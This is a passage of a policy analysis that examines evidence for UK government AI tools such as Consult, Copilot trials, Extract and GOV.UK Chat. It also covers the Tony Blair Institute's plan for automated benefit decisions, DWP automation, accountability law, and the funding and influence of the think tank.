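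That conclusion is weakened because the reviewers again seem to have started from Consult's suggestions. If two editors separately correct the same draft, each edited version will usually be closer to the draft than to the other version, even when the draft is mediocre. The government also reported that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group. It would be fairer to compare the 55 per cent with the share of responses that reviewers left unchanged, which was 64 to 69 per cent according to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*.

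If these percentages all describe the same responses, both groups accepted Consult's themes about half the time. In about another 5 per cent of cases, both groups rejected the themes and agreed on the same correction, so these are the clearest errors. Most of the remaining disagreement was between the reviewers, about answers that people could reasonably read in different ways.

The job was also easier than the number of responses makes it sound. About 96 per cent of the 50,114 responses came through four organised campaigns, one of which used a single template (Independent Water Commission, 2025). Policy experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. That seems sensible, because a technical objection is more likely to appear in those submissions than in a campaign survey.

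When Consult puts an answer under the wrong theme, the harm depends on how many other people made the same point. Missing one of 300 complaints about sewage changes nothing, but a wrong label could hide a flaw that only one person noticed. In the Scottish test, Consult used the label "Other", meant for reasons outside the agreed themes, 47 times, while officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they replaced "No Reason Given". Some of their uses of "Other" were mistakes, but Consult still appears weak at spotting unusual arguments, and a good F1 score can hide this.

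Later tests had mixed results. For a DWP consultation on disability benefits, 125 reviewers checked over 85,000 answers, left 73 per cent unchanged and found no evidence of bias. For a smaller consultation on digital inclusion, officials still had to read all 800 responses to write their report. Even the best of these results would not justify letting software decide benefit claims, as TBI proposes, because a wrong decision can leave someone unable to pay their rent, which is more serious than miscounting a theme in a consultation.

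The UK government now reports in its digital roadmap that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, saving "millions of pounds". An earlier i.AI count listed 26 consultations and savings of just over half a million pounds. Twelve more consultations would not normally increase the savings that much unless they were much bigger or the counting method changed. In September 2026 i.AI was not accepting new consultations, and the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* dates a wider rollout to 2027. Even if Consult eliminated the whole £20 million cost, the saving would be less than 0.05 per cent of the government's £45 billion target.

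### Three trials of Copilot

Office assistants affect far more staff. Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, where it drafts text, summarises meetings and searches a user's files. Three evaluations cover autumn and winter 2024–25. They overlap because the two departments that ran their own studies also took part in the cross-government trial.

For that trial, 12 organisations gave 20,000 staff a licence for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Users estimated their own savings by choosing from a set of time bands, and the trial had no comparison group. Of the 7,115 people who answered the survey, only 2 per cent had never used Copilot, whereas around a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, so keen users were probably more likely to reply. The UK government's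 *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* nevertheless applied the average to all 20,000 staff and equated the result to a year's work by 1,130 people.

DWP (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues without it. Both groups reported how long they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. After adjusting for differences between the groups, DWP's analysts estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

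That estimate depends heavily on the analysts' adjustment for interest in AI. Before it, the saving was 10 to 12 minutes. They suggest that enthusiasts would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, which is possible. But DWP gave the 3,549 licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and asked about their original interest only after they had used Copilot for months, when that experience could have affected their memory.

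It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measures. DWP lists a separate saving for each of eight tasks, from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching, and 19 is their average. These savings add up to 155 minutes, over a third of the working day, but only 30 per cent of users thought they saved more than an hour. DWP presents 19 minutes as the daily saving, which is more plausible, but the figure deserves less confidence than its narrow statistical margin of 17 to 22 minutes suggests. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in jobcentres, whose work is central to TBI's plans for the department.

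The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) draws on diaries in which 300 staff recorded each use of Copilot during one week. For each task, they estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot, and noted whether they had used the result and whether they would otherwise have done the task. The evaluators then counted discarded results and extra tasks as time lost. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. Drafting reports and briefings still saved an average of 1.3 hours. But licence holders used Copilot for only a little more than one action per working day on average.

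The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. Another analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
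| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. The slides are still a useful warning, because measuring only time would have made them look like a success. In the diaries, 22 per cent of staff reported that Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings made the department more productive, though they had not set out to test this and collected little data on it.

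### Minutes saved and TBI's projection

Twenty-six minutes is about 6 per cent of a 7.4-hour working day, and 19 minutes is about 4 per cent. TBI, by contrast, projected that AI could save a fifth of public-sector working time, or 89 minutes a day. At DWP, 89 per cent of users asked about the time they saved had spent it on other work tasks. This may well have improved the department's work, but it did not cut its pay bill.

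A later survey of the whole civil service gives a similar impression. In autumn 2025, 27 per cent of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton 2026, *People Survey 2025*). An hour is less than 3 per cent of a full-time week. The share reporting this saving was 57 per cent in the science and technology department and 22 per cent at DWP and the tax authority, the lowest among major departments. The survey doesn't give the average time saved, and many respondents may not have had a good AI tool.

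TBI's supporters can fairly reply that these trials tested an assistant for tasks like writing emails, while TBI wants to redesign services so that many steps disappear. An official who drafts a letter faster still waits just as long for a manager to approve it, and the trials can't show how much removing such steps would save. Copilot in late 2024 also ran on much weaker models than those of late 2026, and staff were using it for the first time in jobs that had not changed.

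Extract, another i.AI tool, is a better test of purpose-built software. It turns old planning documents into digital records, and i.AI made it available to every council planning department in England in May 2026. In early tests, it took less than a minute to do a task that takes a person one to two hours. But after evaluating it with over 30 planning authorities and 400 records, i.AI estimated that Extract would cut the total time by about half. Staff have to check and correct the records, and the evaluators judged the tool unsuitable for running automatically.

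Halving the time is far better than saving 6 per cent, and it supports TBI's view that AI achieves more when people build it around a particular job. The saving is still only half the time spent on one clerical task. Human checking presumably accounts for most of the difference between a minute and half the original time, and it would also take up much of the officials' time in the middle stage of TBI's scheme for benefit claims. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but a department saves the checking time only when it has enough evidence to stop checking.

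### Answers for the public

TBI's digital public assistant would usually send answers to citizens without an official reading them first. The government's nearest equivalent is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot informed by lessons from Redbox. The government planned to trial it in the GOV.UK app.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit research organisation, has tested how well general AI models answer the questions such a service would get. Its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark contains over 22,000 computer-generated questions, such as how to apply for a benefit, with reference answers based on the government's website. The models were mostly accurate, but every model's answers varied a lot in quality and were sometimes very bad. One model incorrectly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Another answered that a pregnant woman could get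 a maternity grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

Small, freely available models made those mistakes, and a government would probably choose a stronger model and set it up to rely on official guidance. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss. If a service answered a million questions a month and got one in a hundred seriously wrong, it would mislead 10,000 people, most of whom would have no reason to suspect an error. Accuracy also fell when the ODI's researchers made models answer more briefly, which is a problem for a public service because long answers make it harder to find the one fact a person needs.

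### Old systems and poor data

A chatbot can explain the rules using only published guidance, but it needs a person's records to work out what that person is owed. Computer Weekly lists data held in old technology, skills and a lack of leadership among the subjects of a session of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. The government blames outdated systems for billions of pounds in lost productivity.

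Even the simpler tools have this problem. Copilot can search any file that its user has permission to open, so the Government Digital Service warned that it might reveal documents staff should never have had access to. Some DWP staff found that it returned irrelevant files because they contained a matching word. Better models will probably fix the irrelevant results, but somebody has to review the permissions. Similarly, if a department's record of someone's income is wrong or inaccessible, a more capable model in one of TBI's larger systems will still lack the correct figure.

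## Who answers for decisions made with AI, and whose interests does the plan serve?

TBI promises that a named official will answer for every decision, but in the last stage of its earned-autonomy scheme, officials check only a random tenth of routine cases. At 100,000 claims a year, the earlier housing example would produce 2,000 wrong decisions, and officials would see about 200 of them. The people affected by the other 1,800 or so would have to notice the mistakes and challenge them.

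The named official could tell Parliament very accurately how often the system fails, but could not identify the people affected. Many of the 1,800 would probably never come forward. Some would have been overpaid and would have no reason to complain until the department asked for the money back. Others would not know the rules well enough to see that a refusal was wrong.

TBI's safeguards help unevenly. An immediate explanation makes a factual error, such as the wrong income, much easier to spot. It helps less when the system has weighed the evidence badly, because a language model can also write a plausible explanation for a bad decision. People have to opt out before the decision, when nobody knows whether it will be wrong. Reversal could help most if departments used it in bulk, because software errors often share a cause, which human mistakes rarely do. If 150 of the 200 errors in the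 sample came from one misread rule, the department could search the other 90,000 cases for the same fault and expect to find about 1,350 more.

TBI also points out that people get decisions wrong. In their July 2024 paper on the DWP, Macon-Cooney and colleagues report that tribunals overturn more than half of the PIP refusals that claimants appeal, drawing a different conclusion from the same evidence. Officials' errors also led to £0.8 billion of overpayments in 2023–24. AI should be compared with the existing service, but these figures make that service look worse than it is. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all refusals is probably much lower than half. The £0.8 billion is roughly 0.3 per cent of the department's spending.

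The tribunal figure also complicates earned autonomy. Officials and tribunals often disagree about the same file, so the department would have to decide whose judgement counts as correct before it could measure a system's accuracy.

A right to complain also does little good if officials assume that the computer is right. The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance* (2025) quotes a warning from the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti about Horizon, the Post Office accounting system. Horizon's faulty figures led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran branches. Many of them complained, but the Post Office believed the software.

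By January 2026 TBI was putting more emphasis on human control. Large and Wain write that "humans remain in charge" and that trained professionals would make the decisions. But they are describing the layer of live data that warns staff of risks. Elsewhere in the plan, eligibility checks and applications run around the clock without a professional present. The live dashboards that would replace much of today's inspection have the same limitation as the 10 per cent sample. Ministers might see within days that errors were rising, but the data would be anonymous, so a claimant who received a wrong decision would still have to report it.

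### What the law requires

IBM wrote in a 1979 training manual that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Burke, a Scotland Office official, writes in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that this boundary held for decades. Under the Social Security Act 1998, however, a computer may make benefit decisions for the DWP if an official is responsible for its operation. Something like TBI's named official therefore already exists in law, although that person answers for running the computer, which is a lighter duty than answering for each decision.

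Data protection law used to bar organisations from making significant decisions about people by software alone, unless the person explicitly agreed, a contract required it or another law allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule, and since February 2026 organisations have generally been free to make such decisions if they tell the person, let them put their case and contest the result, and offer a human review. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which any disability claim would involve. Shortly before the bill passed, Summers (2025), in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, complained that it would "quietly water down" an already imperfect safeguard.

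The change probably matters less for the DWP than for a bank or an employer, because the 1998 Act already gave the department legal permission. The new safeguards mostly apply after a decision is made, so they too depend on people asking for help.

The 2025 rules cover decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", which could include those in the middle stage of TBI's scheme, where an official approves the software's proposal after reading a summary. An official who approved 200 summaries a day would spend about two minutes on each, and a court might doubt that this was meaningful involvement. TBI's own conditions are stricter than the law in some ways, such as giving everyone a right to opt out in advance.

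### Automation already at work in the DWP

TBI's benefits system is only a design, but the DWP's existing, separate tools show how well the department has handled automation so far.

*Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law-reform charity JUSTICE, says the department stressed at the time that it did not make automated decisions. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, a minister has since told Parliament that the department has deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, which have handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours. That is a saving of less than five minutes a claim, so most of this automation is probably doing small clerical steps and leaving staff to decide entitlement.

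A tool that handles only a small step in a decision can still make mistakes. The Big Issue, a magazine that campaigns against poverty, describes a tool called online medical matching, which the DWP uses for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The tool matches the condition a claimant enters to the closest one on a standard list, and an official then reviews the case. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reports that the first version, in use from 2020 to 2024, found the right match only 35 per cent of the time. For example, it matched chronic fatigue to chronic renal failure.

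The DWP says the current version is 87 per cent accurate. Novara Media doubts this because the department tested only 360 cases, but a random sample of that size would place the true figure between about 83 and 91 per cent, which is precise enough. It matters more whether the 360 cases were typical. It is more worrying that the first version stayed in use for around four years when it was wrong about two times in three. Human review may well have prevented most of the harm, but the last stage of TBI's scheme would remove that review from nine in ten routine cases.

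Another DWP model flags possible fraud among people who ask for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department's own equality analysis, which it released after a freedom of information request, found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials make the final decision on flagged claims, but if a model flags disabled people more often, more of them face extra checks and delays, even when every final decision is right. The Big Issue also reports that poor algorithmic judgement led to wrongful investigations of 200,000 people for housing benefit fraud and error.

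A random check of final decisions would miss this kind of harm, because it happens earlier. Macon-Cooney and colleagues want models to check decisions for bias, and those models would need to cover flags and waiting times as well as outcomes. Amnesty International wants a full, independent review of the DWP's digital systems, and wants the authorities to scrap any that violate human rights.

Outsiders have few ways to look for such problems. Central departments must record their algorithmic tools in a public register, under a common transparency standard. In *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a Fabian Society report on AI in the civil service, Otto and Donaghy (2026) used a 2025 government list to find that public bodies had used the standard only 33 times. The DWP alone has had 38 automations running, although the simpler ones may not need an entry. Otto and Donaghy also question how a published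 record would help an ordinary person get redress. Someone who received a wrong decision would need to know that a tool had played a part, find the right entry, and work out from a general description what had gone wrong in their case.

### Who pays, and who might profit

Clarke (2024) reported in Politico that Larry Ellison had pledged a total of $375 million to TBI. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells cloud computing and has a commercial interest in digitising health records, as TBI recommends that governments do. Computing power was also the largest cost in TBI's 2024 plan. Faculty, which co-wrote that plan and sells AI services to the government, has a more direct interest. Faculty's chief executive and Blair wrote in the foreword to Macon-Cooney and colleagues that "for the most part investing in AI is low-risk, high-reward". Faculty has a commercial reason to make that claim, though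 it could also be true.

TBI says it keeps its intellectual independence whoever funds it, and nothing in the public record shows that Ellison dictated any of its recommendations. Jeegar Kakkad, then its director of government innovation, told Clarke that the institute looks for off-the-shelf technologies that could relieve the pressure on public services. Blair's enthusiasm for AI is not unusual. Clarke notes that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is often cautious about AI, agrees that it holds promise.

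Money can also influence a think tank more subtly, through the questions it chooses to study. Simpler benefit rules would reduce the DWP's need for caseworkers and software, but no technology company would gain much from research into them. Readers can partly protect themselves by checking TBI's arguments, and the main weaknesses in its savings estimates are visible in its published methods, but it is much harder to check what TBI chose not to investigate.

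### Access and influence

TBI has access to senior Labour politicians. Five days after Labour won the July 2024 election, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, and the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden spoke at TBI's annual conference. Kakkad had advised Labour's leadership in opposition, and a Faculty employee had worked on secondment in the office of Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary. Clarke also describes Faculty's founders as friends of Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the Conservative prime minister Boris Johnson.

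People have also moved from government to TBI. Laura Gilbert led i.AI before she became TBI's senior director of AI, and she still makes the case for AI in government, most recently in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026). Her experience is an obvious reason to hire her, but it also means that one of TBI's leading advocates of government AI helped to create the government's own tools.

Gilbert reportedly attended the first meeting of a Treasury panel on AI in the public sector on 25 February 2026, along with Faculty's Paul Maltby and Nicola Hodson, who chairs IBM in Britain and Ireland. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, reports that the panel would examine individual programmes, advise on spreading successful ones, and feed into efficiency work before the next spending review. James Murray, the chief secretary to the Treasury,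 wanted "hard truths" and advice on investment priorities. Companies that build these systems know a lot about why the systems fail, but have less reason to advise a department to buy nothing. The Treasury said it would combine the panel's work with input from academia and the wider public sector, which could correct for this if it gives those advisers equal weight.

It is harder to show that access changed policy. The previous Conservative government launched i.AI in November 2023, six months before TBI's main report. Government analysts produced the estimate behind TBI's £40 billion figure, so in that case Whitehall influenced the institute. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government created an AI Taskforce that looks much like the "AI Mission Control" TBI had asked for. But the government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), names the pandemic's Vaccines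 Taskforce as a model, and Otto and Donaghy had also called for a central body in Number 10. Proving influence would require something like minutes or drafts showing that officials changed a plan on TBI's advice. Shared ideas and access are weaker evidence, though they make influence quite likely.

### Dependence on AI companies

The government's Humphrey tools run on language models from private companies. In 2025 the government disclosed, in response to a freedom of information request, that Consult, Lex and Parlex ran on OpenAI's GPT models, while Redbox used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ed Newton-Rex, who made the request, campaigns against AI companies that train on copyrighted work without permission. He told The Guardian that the government could not regulate these companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings". He also wanted the government to keep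 public records of Humphrey's mistakes.

The government replied that using the technology "in no way limits our ability to regulate it", and compared itself to the NHS, which buys medicines and also regulates them rigorously. The government had no overarching deal with the AI companies. It paid for models as it used them, through existing cloud contracts, and could switch when a better one appeared.

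The comparison with medicines is a good one, but it also shows that AI lacks an independent licensing body. A separate agency decides which medicines may go on sale in Britain, and the hospitals that buy them do not control it. The AI Security Institute tests models but does not license them, and the July 2026 announcement moved responsibility for it into the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses the Taskforce, whose job includes spreading AI across the public sector.

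Switching models is fairly easy for a tool that drafts minutes. It would be harder in TBI's plan, because a benefits system would be given autonomy based on tests with one model, and those results would not apply to the next. Each time a supplier retired a model, the department would have to repeat the tests or accept an unknown error rate.

The government is now working with AI companies on services for the public too. Civil Service World's *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* reports that Anthropic will help build and pilot an assistant, starting with career advice for job-seekers. The assistant resembles TBI's digital public assistant, but it is optional and will start by giving advice, so a bad answer would be easier to ignore than a wrong benefit decision.

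### The view from the civil service

TBI's larger savings depend on cutting about a million public-sector jobs. Otto and Donaghy studied how senior and middle-ranking officials see the arrival of AI. The officials' union, the FDA, supported the work, though the Fabian Society describes it as editorially independent. Otto and Donaghy surveyed 2,067 FDA members in August and September 2025 and held focus groups with 30 civil servants. FDA members are mostly managers and professionals, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of the junior staff who process claims. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

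The managers were more enthusiastic about AI than one might expect from a union-backed survey. Sixty-two per cent agreed that it would improve how their department serves the public, and 17 per cent disagreed. Forty-one per cent wanted faster adoption, and 34 per cent opposed it. Yet only 29 per cent said anyone had consulted them about AI at work, while 66 per cent wanted a bigger part in shaping its use. Only 27 per cent thought their employer had helped them develop the skills they needed.

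Nearly half of respondents were at least moderately concerned about AI in their department. Of the 1,087 who explained their worries, just 3 per cent described something that had actually gone wrong, usually an error that nobody had caught. This is mildly reassuring, but nine-tenths of those who had come across AI at work mentioned only basic personal uses, so the finding is weak evidence of what would happen if software decided cases.

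Otto and Donaghy support automation and object mainly to cutting staff too early. They expect productivity to dip while an organisation changes its systems and then to rise above its old level. If managers cut jobs during the dip, the remaining staff will be too busy running the old service to build the new one. The accounts would show a saving even as the service got worse. Otto and Donaghy therefore want the government to accept higher costs at first and look for savings once the new systems are stable.

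Otto and Donaghy's main cautionary example is Doge, the American cost-cutting drive, which they say cost taxpayers at least $21.7 billion. That figure comes from the office of Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator who opposed the programme, and Doge was not a careful attempt at automation. Their argument about timing is more convincing. TBI would spread its cuts over a decade, which leaves time to follow the order they recommend, but a Treasury short of money may not wait. The chancellor had already committed to cutting running costs by 15 per cent by the end of the decade.

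Some officials also worried that using AI would weaken their own judgement. One feared that colleagues who gave it complex tasks would never develop the skills the work requires. This matters for TBI's named official, because someone who reviews a tenth of the cases needs to recognise a bad decision, and people usually learn to do that by making many decisions themselves. After ten years of automation, a department might have few people left with that experience. Otto and Donaghy propose protecting "analogue" skills through secondments to the front line and apprenticeship-style learning.

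A workforce plan would be the natural place to decide how many experienced caseworkers to keep. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that the government has postponed its civil service plan twice, from summer 2025 to the end of that year and then to the first half of 2026.

### Burnham's government

Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, chairs the AI Taskforce and reports to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named Ollie Ilott as the senior official in charge. The Taskforce covers growth as well as public services, so its remit is broader than that of the unit TBI proposed.

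Liz Kendall, a member of the governing party who was technology secretary earlier in 2026, thinks this is not enough. She writes in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that AI has not so far been a top priority for the government, and she wants it included throughout the coming ten-year plan and the next spending review.

Burnham has been talking more about the dangers of AI. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He also confirmed that a cyberattack, probably using AI tools, had hit the DWP, and proposed a rapid review of every department's defences. The attack matters for TBI's plan because linked records would be a more valuable target, even if departments shared only short answers about each person. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs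 to be ready for AI disruption* (December 2026) also focuses on how Burnham's government can manage the risks.

Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, lists four principles that Burnham has set out: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. Khan objects that principles are not laws, and the government has not committed to new laws. The first principle could mean very different things for a benefits office. It rules out the last stage of TBI's plan if a person has to approve each decision, but the plan already complies if it is enough that somebody can override the system or switch it off.
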